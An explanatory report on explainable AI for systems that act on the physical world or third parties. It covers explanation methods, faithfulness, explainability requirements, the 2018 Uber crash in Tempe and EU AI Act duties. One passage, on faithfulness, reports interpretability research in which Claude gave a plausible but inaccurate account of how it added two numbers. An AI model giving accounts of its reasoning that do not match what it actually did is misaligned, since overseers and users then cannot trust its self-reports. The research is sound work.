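# Explaining AI decisions that act on the physical world or on third parties

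## Who needs an explanation from an AI system, and what for

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed mostly because of machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes rules that another programmer can read. A machine-learning system instead adjusts its internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. The finished model may hold millions of these values, none of them labelled, so an engineer can inspect every one and still not know why the system braked, slowed a pump or turned down a loan.

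An explanation hardly matters when an AI system recommends a film, but it matters a good deal when the system steers a car or runs part of a power grid, or when a company uses it to make decisions about people who never chose to deal with it. In a technical specification, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The definition should mention the audience because people who ask about the same event often want to know different things.

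### One drop in pressure

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* notes that water-company staff decide every day which pumps to run. If a company handed this choice to a learned controller, the controller might slow the pumps at two in the morning to save electricity, causing the pressure to fall in one hillside district. At least five people may have a question about what happened.

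| Who asks | What they want to know | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Is this drop intended or is it a fault, and should I step in? | Seconds or minutes |
| Engineer | Does the controller do this whenever demand is low? | Days |
| Accident investigator | A fire crew found a weak hydrant that night. What did the controller measure, and why did it slow the pumps? | Months |
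| Regulator | Can the pressure fall below the permitted minimum under any conditions? | Months, ideally before approval |
| Resident | Why my street, and who can put it right? | Days or weeks, if an answer comes at all |

An explanation here means information that answers a particular person's question about why a system did something or will do it. A chart of a pressure controller's behaviour at every possible pressure could be exactly what an engineer wants, but it is no use to an operator while an alarm is sounding.

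In this report, the operator is the person or team that supervises or works with the system while it runs. The deployer is the water company, which uses the controller under its own authority. The provider is the firm that developed the controller and put it on the market. The resident is a third party, someone who did not build or buy the system and does not run it, but is affected by its decisions.

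Those effects can arise in two ways. Some decisions have a physical result, as when the pressure drops, the car fails to brake or the ship turns. Others serve one party's interest and harm another's, as when a lender's scoring model rejects an applicant to protect the lender from bad debts. A pedestrian has no chance to question a car before it hits them, and afterwards the manufacturer may hold the evidence in its logs. A rejected applicant has time to ask, and EU law gives some of these applicants a right to an explanation, but the lender has a commercial reason to keep its model private. The pump case involves some of both, since the company keeps the saving and people on the hillside get a weaker supply.

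### What the explanation is for

In *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia and colleagues matched people's reasons for wanting an explanation to the technical methods that might supply one. They list six purposes and eight groups of people, from patients and mortgage applicants to insurers and courts. Clarity comes first because the other purposes depend on it. People also want to check that a system complies with the law, judge how much confidence to place in an output, give consent or keep control, challenge a decision, and improve the system.

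The purpose of an explanation determines what it must cover and when it is needed. A doctor deciding whether to accept a recommendation needs a local explanation, which covers a single output, when that output appears. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system needs a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole, before the system goes into use. Someone who contests a decision needs a local explanation afterwards. Ward makes much the same distinction in *Interpretability requirements*, where developers mostly need global explanations, while end users and accident investigators need local ones. McDermid and colleagues based their scheme on their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they ask for empirical work to confirm it, so it is best read as a sensible first guess.

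Timing rules out more explanation methods than one might expect. The method McDermid and colleagues demonstrated took one or two minutes on a modest computer. An engineer can wait that long, but an operator often can't. An operator's explanation has to support situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of highly automated cars could use explanations in the moment at all. They suggest it may be justifiable to use a more powerful model in those cars and keep the explanation methods for analysing incidents. That is a defensible engineering choice, but it leaves the driver without an explanation while the car is moving.

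A factory system similar to the imaginary pump provides a real example of a global explanation. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a learned controller for compressed air that saves about 4% of the energy by holding a lower average pressure than the installed industrial controller. To see what it had learned, the researchers fixed the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, varied the forecast demand and recorded the controller's output. At lower pressures, it increased compressor output as demand rose, as a human engineer would. The resulting curves describe the controller's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A shift supervisor could not learn from the curves alone why a particular compressor stopped on Tuesday afternoon.

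### Where the explanation comes from

When nobody can read a model directly, engineers use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of it. A common kind scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used tool, makes many small changes to a single input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for similar inputs. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation.

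Other tools use Shapley values, a method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Suppose the pumps normally run at 60% of capacity but ran at 40% tonight, and only the demand forecast and the electricity price were unusual. Testers run the model with tonight's forecast and a normal price and get 50%. With tonight's price and a normal forecast, they get 58%. The forecast therefore lowers the output by 10 points if it changes first and by 18 if it changes second, an average of 14. The price lowers it by 2 points if it changes first and by 10 if it changes second, an average of 6. The two averages add up to the full 20-point drop.

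This calculation is easy with two inputs, but each further input doubles the number of combinations. Thirty inputs give more than a billion, so practical tools such as SHAP estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly. The same test runs also yield a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if a given input had been different. For example, the pumps would have run at 58% with a normal forecast. A resident or a rejected applicant would probably find such a statement more useful than a list of scores.

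McDermid and colleagues show what such a method can add to ordinary performance figures. They took two neural networks that predict from intensive-care records whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%, so a regulator looking at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either. They then used DeepLIFT, a tool that scores inputs by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on a neutral reference input. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breathing. The other gave more weight to age and gender. A regulator can use these scores to decide what to ask next, but McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the less accurate network is fairer, since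 making a model blind to a characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias.

An inherently interpretable model needs no second method to explain it. A small decision tree for the pumps might run one pump if forecast demand is below 200 litres a second and electricity is expensive, and two otherwise. Anyone in the control room can read that rule, and it explains both the whole model and any single decision. But ISO/IEC (2025) noted in the draft it circulated in March, before publishing the specification, that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, even when people have full access to it.

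Some researchers argue that only interpretable models should make critical decisions. McDermid and colleagues disagree, because simple models are less powerful than many alternatives and might do the job worse. Which side has the better case depends on how much worse the interpretable model performs on the task at hand, which has to be measured.

### Faithful and merely plausible accounts

A faithful explanation reflects what produced the decision, while a plausible one sounds reasonable to the person who hears it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) traces this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which the company's language model Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network computed a rough total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give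 95. When a user asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which was a plausible explanation but not the method it had used.

The wording of the reply would not have revealed this. The researchers found out by tracing activity inside the network, which at the time took a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of tens of words. Other tests of faithfulness take less effort, but each relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

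The March draft from ISO/IEC separates a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. The draft accepts either as the basis of an explanation, which leaves some room for confusion. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would qualify as an explanation, since carrying the 1 is sufficient to reach 95. An accident investigator needs the rationale, because a good reason to slow the pumps does not help the investigation if a faulty sensor slowed them.

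Even a faithful explanation may not answer the question a person is asking. Suppose the pumps did slow because electricity was expensive. The resident may accept that and still ask why anyone let electricity prices count against fire hydrant pressure. McDermid and colleagues make the general point that explanation methods describe how a model reached its output but do not supply good reasons for it. Those reasons have to come from the people who chose the data, the objective and the limits.

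### Explanation as a testable requirement

Before engineers can build an explanation and testers can check it, somebody has to write down what it must achieve. This is hard in practice. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at the manufacturer Daimler Truck try to write explainability requirements for a side-guard assistant, a safety feature that detects people beside a truck. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. They tended to drift towards familiar properties such as performance and safety, and they were unsure how to make the requirements measurable. When validating the requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanation would help a driver. The findings are preliminary and come from only eight people at one company, but the participants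 had experience with AI projects and knew the feature.

One solution is to test whether a system has a particular function. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on transparency for autonomous systems. In work on operators' displays, transparency means how much of a system's inputs, reasoning and plans the screen shows, but the draft uses the word more broadly. The standard grades a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people. For accident investigators, a robot reaches level 2 if it keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs, and level 4 if it also logs the reasons for its high-level decisions. For end users, level 3 requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has each feature.

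That gives companies a usable test they can apply before building anything. The test is weaker at judging the quality of explanations. The draft defines transparency as honest information, but checking that a system has an answer button is much easier than checking that its answers are true. The draft also serves bystanders poorly, because the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for them concern recognising a machine as a machine and knowing what data it collects, neither of which tells a bystander why the machine did what it did.

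*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It lists five parts of an explanation: a piece of information, a representative of the group that receives it, the thing to explain, the context, and the goal. An explanation can come before, during or after the event. The paper also draws a set of requirements from existing research and includes the two most important in its definition of an explanation. The explanation must be correct, meaning that someone can deduce it from provably correct models of the system and its context, and it must measurably help the recipient to understand.

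For the pumps, a requirement in this spirit needs numbers. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, advise writers to state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, to keep each requirement to one thing, and to use measurable criteria. One of their failed examples asked for explanations that would make a mathematics app easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts of the app were hard, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check the result. A better set for the control room might look like this, with invented thresholds:

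- When the controller lowers the pressure in any district by more than half a bar, the operator's screen shows within five seconds which reading contributed most to the change.
- In simulator trials, at least nine in ten operators who see the message judge correctly whether the drop is intended.
- When testers set the named reading back to its normal value in the simulator, the drop shrinks by at least half.

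The second item measures understanding and the third is a rough check on faithfulness. Neither provides the proof that Leue and colleagues want. They argue that proof is achievable because the systems they have in mind correspond to models from the ground up, though they concede that models of the surrounding context involve idealisation. That may hold for a traffic-light controller that engineers specified line by line. Proof would be hard to achieve for a trained neural network, which may have no complete model other than itself.

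Leue and colleagues use a traffic-management system to illustrate how explanations can differ in content, form and timing depending on the recipient. A passenger in an automated car learns, without asking, that roadworks have made another route faster. An ambulance driver asks for the quickest safe way through a junction and receives a route with live images to check it against. They invented both scenes and did not measure whether anyone understood the explanations. Neither scene includes third parties such as a cyclist at the junction or residents of the street that takes the diverted traffic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends drawing up requirements with representative samples of all the stakeholders. Including third parties means someone has to find them, because they are not customers and may not know that the system exists.

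For any AI decision that acts on the physical world or on third parties, it is worth finding out who asked for an explanation, how much time they had, what explanation they got, whether it was faithful to the system, and who answered for the outcome. Sometimes no one did. An accountability gap exists where nobody can compel anyone to give reasons for a harm, or where it would be unfair to hold any particular person or company responsible for it.

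## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber was the provider and deployer, and Herzberg was the third party.

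The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, spent 20 months investigating the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's logs to reconstruct how the system classified Herzberg at each moment.

### The last six seconds

The system located objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted each object's path from where things with that label usually go and from the object's earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. If an object's label changed, the system did not use the earlier positions in its next prediction, so it predicted paths poorly for someone whose label kept changing.

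| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
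| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds first alert; plans a gradual slowdown |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but the system discarded the evidence of this each time it changed how it classified her. When a classification lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a bicycle would.

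The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and calculate another path, and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began.

When the one-second delay ended, the system would brake hard only if it could prevent the crash within set limits on how strongly and how suddenly it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The system counted a situation as an emergency only if avoiding a crash required braking beyond those same limits, so the delay could help only if the hazard eased by itself. Herzberg was still in front of the car when the alert sounded. Vasquez took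 the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### Which message could still have helped

While the system logged labels and predicted paths, Vasquez had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement and let her note unusual events. It gave no alert while the label was changing. She was looking down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it, so a more detailed screen would probably have made little difference, and a useful alert would have had to be audible.

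To prevent the crash, a warning had to come early enough for Vasquez to react and for the brakes to stop the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about 2 seconds before the impact. That estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate that Tempe police found the car could achieve, stopping from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, and the car covered its last 70 feet in little more than a second. Vasquez looked up about 1 second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, so she took about 1.7 seconds to react. Earlier in the drive, she took control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, though that may have been a less urgent moment.

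On these figures, Vasquez could not have stopped in time if the system had alerted her 1.2 seconds before impact, when it recognised the emergency, or even at 1.5 seconds, when it first placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane. An alert at 4.2 seconds, when the label had already changed twice, would have been much better. With a reaction time of 1.7 seconds, Vasquez would have braked 2.5 seconds before impact, early enough even by the NTSB's estimate. With a reaction time of 3 seconds, she would have braked 1.2 seconds before impact, at the very limit of being able to stop in time.

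At 4.2 seconds before impact, the system had no danger to report because it predicted that the object would stay out of the car's way. It could only have given a true and useful warning by reporting its uncertainty, perhaps with a tone and the words "unidentified object ahead". Whether that was practical depends on how often the system changed objects' labels in ordinary driving. If the tone had sounded every few minutes for parked vans, operators would soon have ignored it. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company probably had enough recordings to check.

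Automatic braking might have done more than any message. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off when Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with both systems on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

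### Explanations for engineers and investigators

The logs also contained facts that Vasquez could not have used in those seconds but that were valuable later. One was that the system discarded an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label. Uber's engineers had fixed this by December 2018, when the company resumed testing on public roads. The system by then also allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, no longer had the one-second delay, and could brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash. Uber ran its September 2018 software on a simulation of the crash, and the NTSB reports that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This counterfactual is useful to an investigator, though Uber produced it about its own product.

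Some of this information could also have helped operators before they set off. Knowing that the car will not brake hard when a crash looks unavoidable would tell them that the last few seconds depend entirely on them. Uber's training did cover the system's limitations and included practice with motorised dummies that acted as jaywalkers. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor in the crash.

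The logs were a faithful but partial explanation, because the system had used the labels and predictions they recorded to drive. Investigators checked the speeds and movements against the Volvo's separate recorders. They relied on Uber for the rest, and the company gave them the data and a playback. Victims of a Tesla crash in Florida (covered in a later section) had more trouble getting such data.

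The reason for the labels is less clear. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere it writes that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not expect them to cross there, and that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The logs show why a wrong label led to a wrong prediction, but not what caused the wrong label. To investigate that, an engineer would need one of the post-hoc methods described earlier, or perhaps a newer kind of driving model that outputs reasons for its decisions.

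Within days of the crash, long before the logs became public, news outlets were showing dashcam footage that made Herzberg look harder to see than she was. In the footage, she emerges from darkness about 2 seconds before the impact, which seemed to support Vasquez's statement to police that she "came out of nowhere". When police returned to the road at the same hour with an officer in similar dark clothes, the officer driving the car could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators also found the road considerably easier to see than the video suggested.

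### An inattentive operator and reliable automation

The evidence against Vasquez is strong. She looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last 3 minutes. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road during the first loop of the route. Sperling (2018) reported that police obtained Hulu records showing that her account had been streaming *The Voice* for about 42 minutes before the crash.

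Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, some of the distraction came from her job. But in every account her eyes were off the road, and company policy banned phone use while driving.

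The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It also described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. Studies in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial plants have found the same effect, which gets worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and each uneventful trip made watching the road seem less necessary.

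Complacency does not fully excuse Vasquez. Attention can drift without anyone choosing it, but her show had been playing since before the car reached a public road. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, disputes the NTSB's conclusion that she caused the crash. It argues that people supervising self-driving cars perform much worse than people driving ordinary ones, and that the NTSB emphasised this in its analysis and then contradicted it in its conclusion. The criticism has some force, because the estimate of 2 to 4 seconds covers only what an attentive driver could have done, not how many supervisors would still be attentive on their seventy-fourth trip.

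Liu and Xu (2025) propose a stricter test in *Human-controllable AI*. They argue that meaningful human control requires people to understand what the system is doing, and to be able to intervene effectively and trace responsibility for the result. Vasquez could intervene, since touching the brake or turning the wheel would have given her control at once. But she had almost no means of understanding how the system was handling the object ahead. Investigators could trace responsibility afterwards using the logs.

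Liu and Xu also warn that autonomous systems can act faster than people can react, which makes direct supervision impossible. In Tempe, however, the system was slow. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, although Herzberg was within an attentive driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before it. The supervisor had to stay alert enough to notice that the system had missed something, and speed alone does not solve that problem.

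### The company's part

Uber had made the driver's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had also helped watch the road and, in the NTSB's view, had served as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

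The company also had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber knew phones were a problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

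Uber and Volvo had a technical reason to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system controlled the brakes. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing its radar frequency and working out such a rule with Volvo.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

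### Who answered for the death

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter of March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case (Polk, 2019). She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the crash video probably did not show events accurately.

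In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, uses the case to ask whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The court never had to decide that question, because in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because sending her out alone had made an eventual crash inevitable.

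*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described this pattern before the case reached court. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who serves as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish expects this to happen most often after a highly publicised accident, when the system has worked as designed and a human was in a position to step in. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not tell that it had malfunctioned, the facts emerged slowly, and the manufacturer was blamed.

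Much of the definition of a moral crumple zone fits Tempe. Uber's system did what its designers had specified, including the delay and the late alert. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez could face charges. She was the only person convicted. The phrase "little control" fits less well. Vasquez had no say over the software, the staffing or the alerts, but she had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. It seems fair to hold her responsible for not looking. The crumple zone better describes how everyone else's share of the blame fell on her too.

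Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues, more radically, that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict how it will behave, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for what it does. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

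The labels in Tempe partly support this argument, because nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would take this particular woman for a vehicle, then for something unknown, then for a bicycle. But Uber's engineers knew that it would sometimes mislabel people, and its trainers knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. People had written the rules that determined what the car did after a wrong label. Other people had decided to remove the second operator and leave the camera recordings unwatched. Uber reversed or changed all of these choices within nine months, which it could hardly have done if they had been beyond anyone's control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and this crash is a good example.

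Enforcement was missing. The NTSB traced the company's choices in detail, but it can only make recommendations, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test, and federal safety reports were voluntary. The company did face consequences, as Arizona's governor suspended its testing there eight days after the crash and Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days. But Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement spared Uber a trial that might have set a precedent on liability. That left criminal law, and Polk's letter clearing the company gave no reasons.

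## What the EU AI Act owes operators and affected people

Arizona let Uber test its car without applying for permission, so nobody outside the company had to check in advance what the person in the driver's seat could see or understand. The EU AI Act requires companies to prepare much of that information before a system goes into use. One reason for such rules, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether, for example, an applicant for a public benefit has been unfairly disadvantaged.

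The Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and safety in the water supply, or because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under other EU laws. The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. This report has so far used the word for the person at the screen, whose task the Act calls "human oversight".

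### Who owes what to whom

Article 13 sets out what the provider owes the deployer. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must come with instructions that state its purpose, tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and any foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of this is global explanation. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain particular outputs, but only "where applicable", so a provider can probably comply without building in that ability if deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

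Article 14 comes closest to a duty towards the operator. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limits.

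Uber's car would have met parts of Article 14's test, since Vasquez could take over at once and had learned the system's limitations in training. It would have done badly on detecting anomalies, because her tablet gave no sign that the software had trouble classifying Herzberg. But Article 14 does not specify how soon an overseer must be able to notice a problem, so a warning could satisfy it and still come too late. Someone still has to set a specific time limit. An operator who finds the display confusing can complain to a regulator, but Article 14 gives them no personal right to a better one.

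Under Article 12, providers must build in automatic logging of events throughout the system's life. The article does not specifically require a record of the reasons for each decision, while the draft IEEE standard does at its higher levels. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the relevant articles, shows that providers must also keep the logs they control. Six months is short compared with the 20 months the Tempe investigation took, and a person who doesn't know that an AI system was involved may take more than six months to start asking.

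The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's other duties. The deployer must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. It must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system in their workplace. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This last duty matters because people are unlikely to ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about.

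Of the five articles, only Article 86 lets an affected person demand an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer takes a decision based on output from an Annex III system, and that decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, but they do not have to prove this first. The deployer then owes them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

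A deployer could probably satisfy Article 86 without revealing how the model works. It might explain that software scored the claim, a caseworker reviewed the score, and the claimant's income was above the limit. If the caseworker had simply accepted the score, the income limit would be a justification and not the real cause. It would be hard to call that explanation meaningful, but Article 86 contains no test of whether an explanation matches how the decision was made. The right to an explanation also does not apply where other EU law, mainly data-protection law, already provides it.

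### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the harmonised standards had appeared. The legislators chose fixed dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so the new dates will hold even if the remaining standards are late.

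Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a model rather than individual units, so if a supplier sells a single pump controller before December 2027, water companies can keep buying that model for years without taking on the new duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

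The amendment did not postpone Article 86, at least on its wording. It postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation seems to have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed part. If a benefits claimant asked for an explanation today, the authority could reply that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. It could also invoke the exemption for older systems, which covers the whole Act apart from its bans. The authority seems to have the better argument, and some claimants may have to wait until 2030.

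### A water cut-off and a refused benefit claim

Suppose that in 2028 a water company installs a new controller that closes valves when it detects a burst main, and it cuts off water to a district of 900 homes. In the same year, a city's new benefits system scores a claim for housing support as ineligible, and a caseworker refuses the claim. Assume that both systems are high-risk.

| Who asks | Water controller | Benefits system |
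|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Gets instructions on accuracy, known risks, interpreting the output and using the logs | Gets the same |
| Operator or caseworker | Must be able to understand the alarm, overrule the controller and stop it | Must be able to understand the score and disregard it |
| Regulator | Gets incident reports and the company's cooperation | Gets the same from the city |
| Affected person, without asking | Probably gets nothing | Learns that the city uses a high-risk AI system |
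| Affected person, on request | Has no right to an explanation under Article 86 | Gets the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The claimant's right to an explanation under Article 86 could be quite useful because it can apply even when the software only advises. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) discusses fraud detection, where an algorithm selects people and officials then investigate them. Data-protection law often gives these people no right to an explanation, because a human takes the final decision.

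AlgoSoc also warns that deployers may be tempted to describe their systems as posing no significant risk of harm, for example because they only do preparatory work. A system on the Annex III list that meets this description does not count as high-risk. The worry is fair, but this exemption is narrower for benefits systems than for many other uses. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), which reprints the list with the legislators' reasons, shows that systems that profile people always count as posing a significant risk. A system that scores claimants on their personal circumstances would normally be profiling them.

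The resident gets much less. Article 26 requires deployers to notify people of decisions "related to natural persons", and the company can argue that closing a valve is a decision about a pipe. If she thought the company had broken the Act, she could complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces it. A public body that protects fundamental rights can also obtain documents through that authority. Neither route entitles her to be told why the valve closed. If she depends on a dialysis machine at home, the cut-off may endanger her health more directly than a refused claim would endanger the claimant's, but the exclusion still applies.

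### Why infrastructure is different

Article 86 excludes "systems listed under point 2" of Annex III from the right to an explanation. These are AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, and "in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". Article 86 gives no reason for the exclusion. AlgoSoc notes that the Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation, because the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm. Negotiators added the right later, with little discussion of its implications.

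The legislators gave different reasons for putting infrastructure and benefits on the high-risk list, according to the recitals that Springlex reprints. Infrastructure is listed because a failure could endanger many people at once and disrupt ordinary life. Benefits are listed because claimants depend on the authority, and a wrong decision can infringe their rights, including the right to an effective remedy. On that view, a burst main is a safety problem for engineers, while someone whose claim is refused needs reasons in order to appeal. This plausibly explains the exclusion, though it is an inference from the reasons for listing each use.

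It works less well when a safety system has to choose who bears the harm. Suppose a grid is close to collapse and a controller cuts power to one district to save the rest. The people in that district could reasonably ask why they were chosen and whether they will be chosen again next time, which is more like a benefits dispute than a broken pipe.

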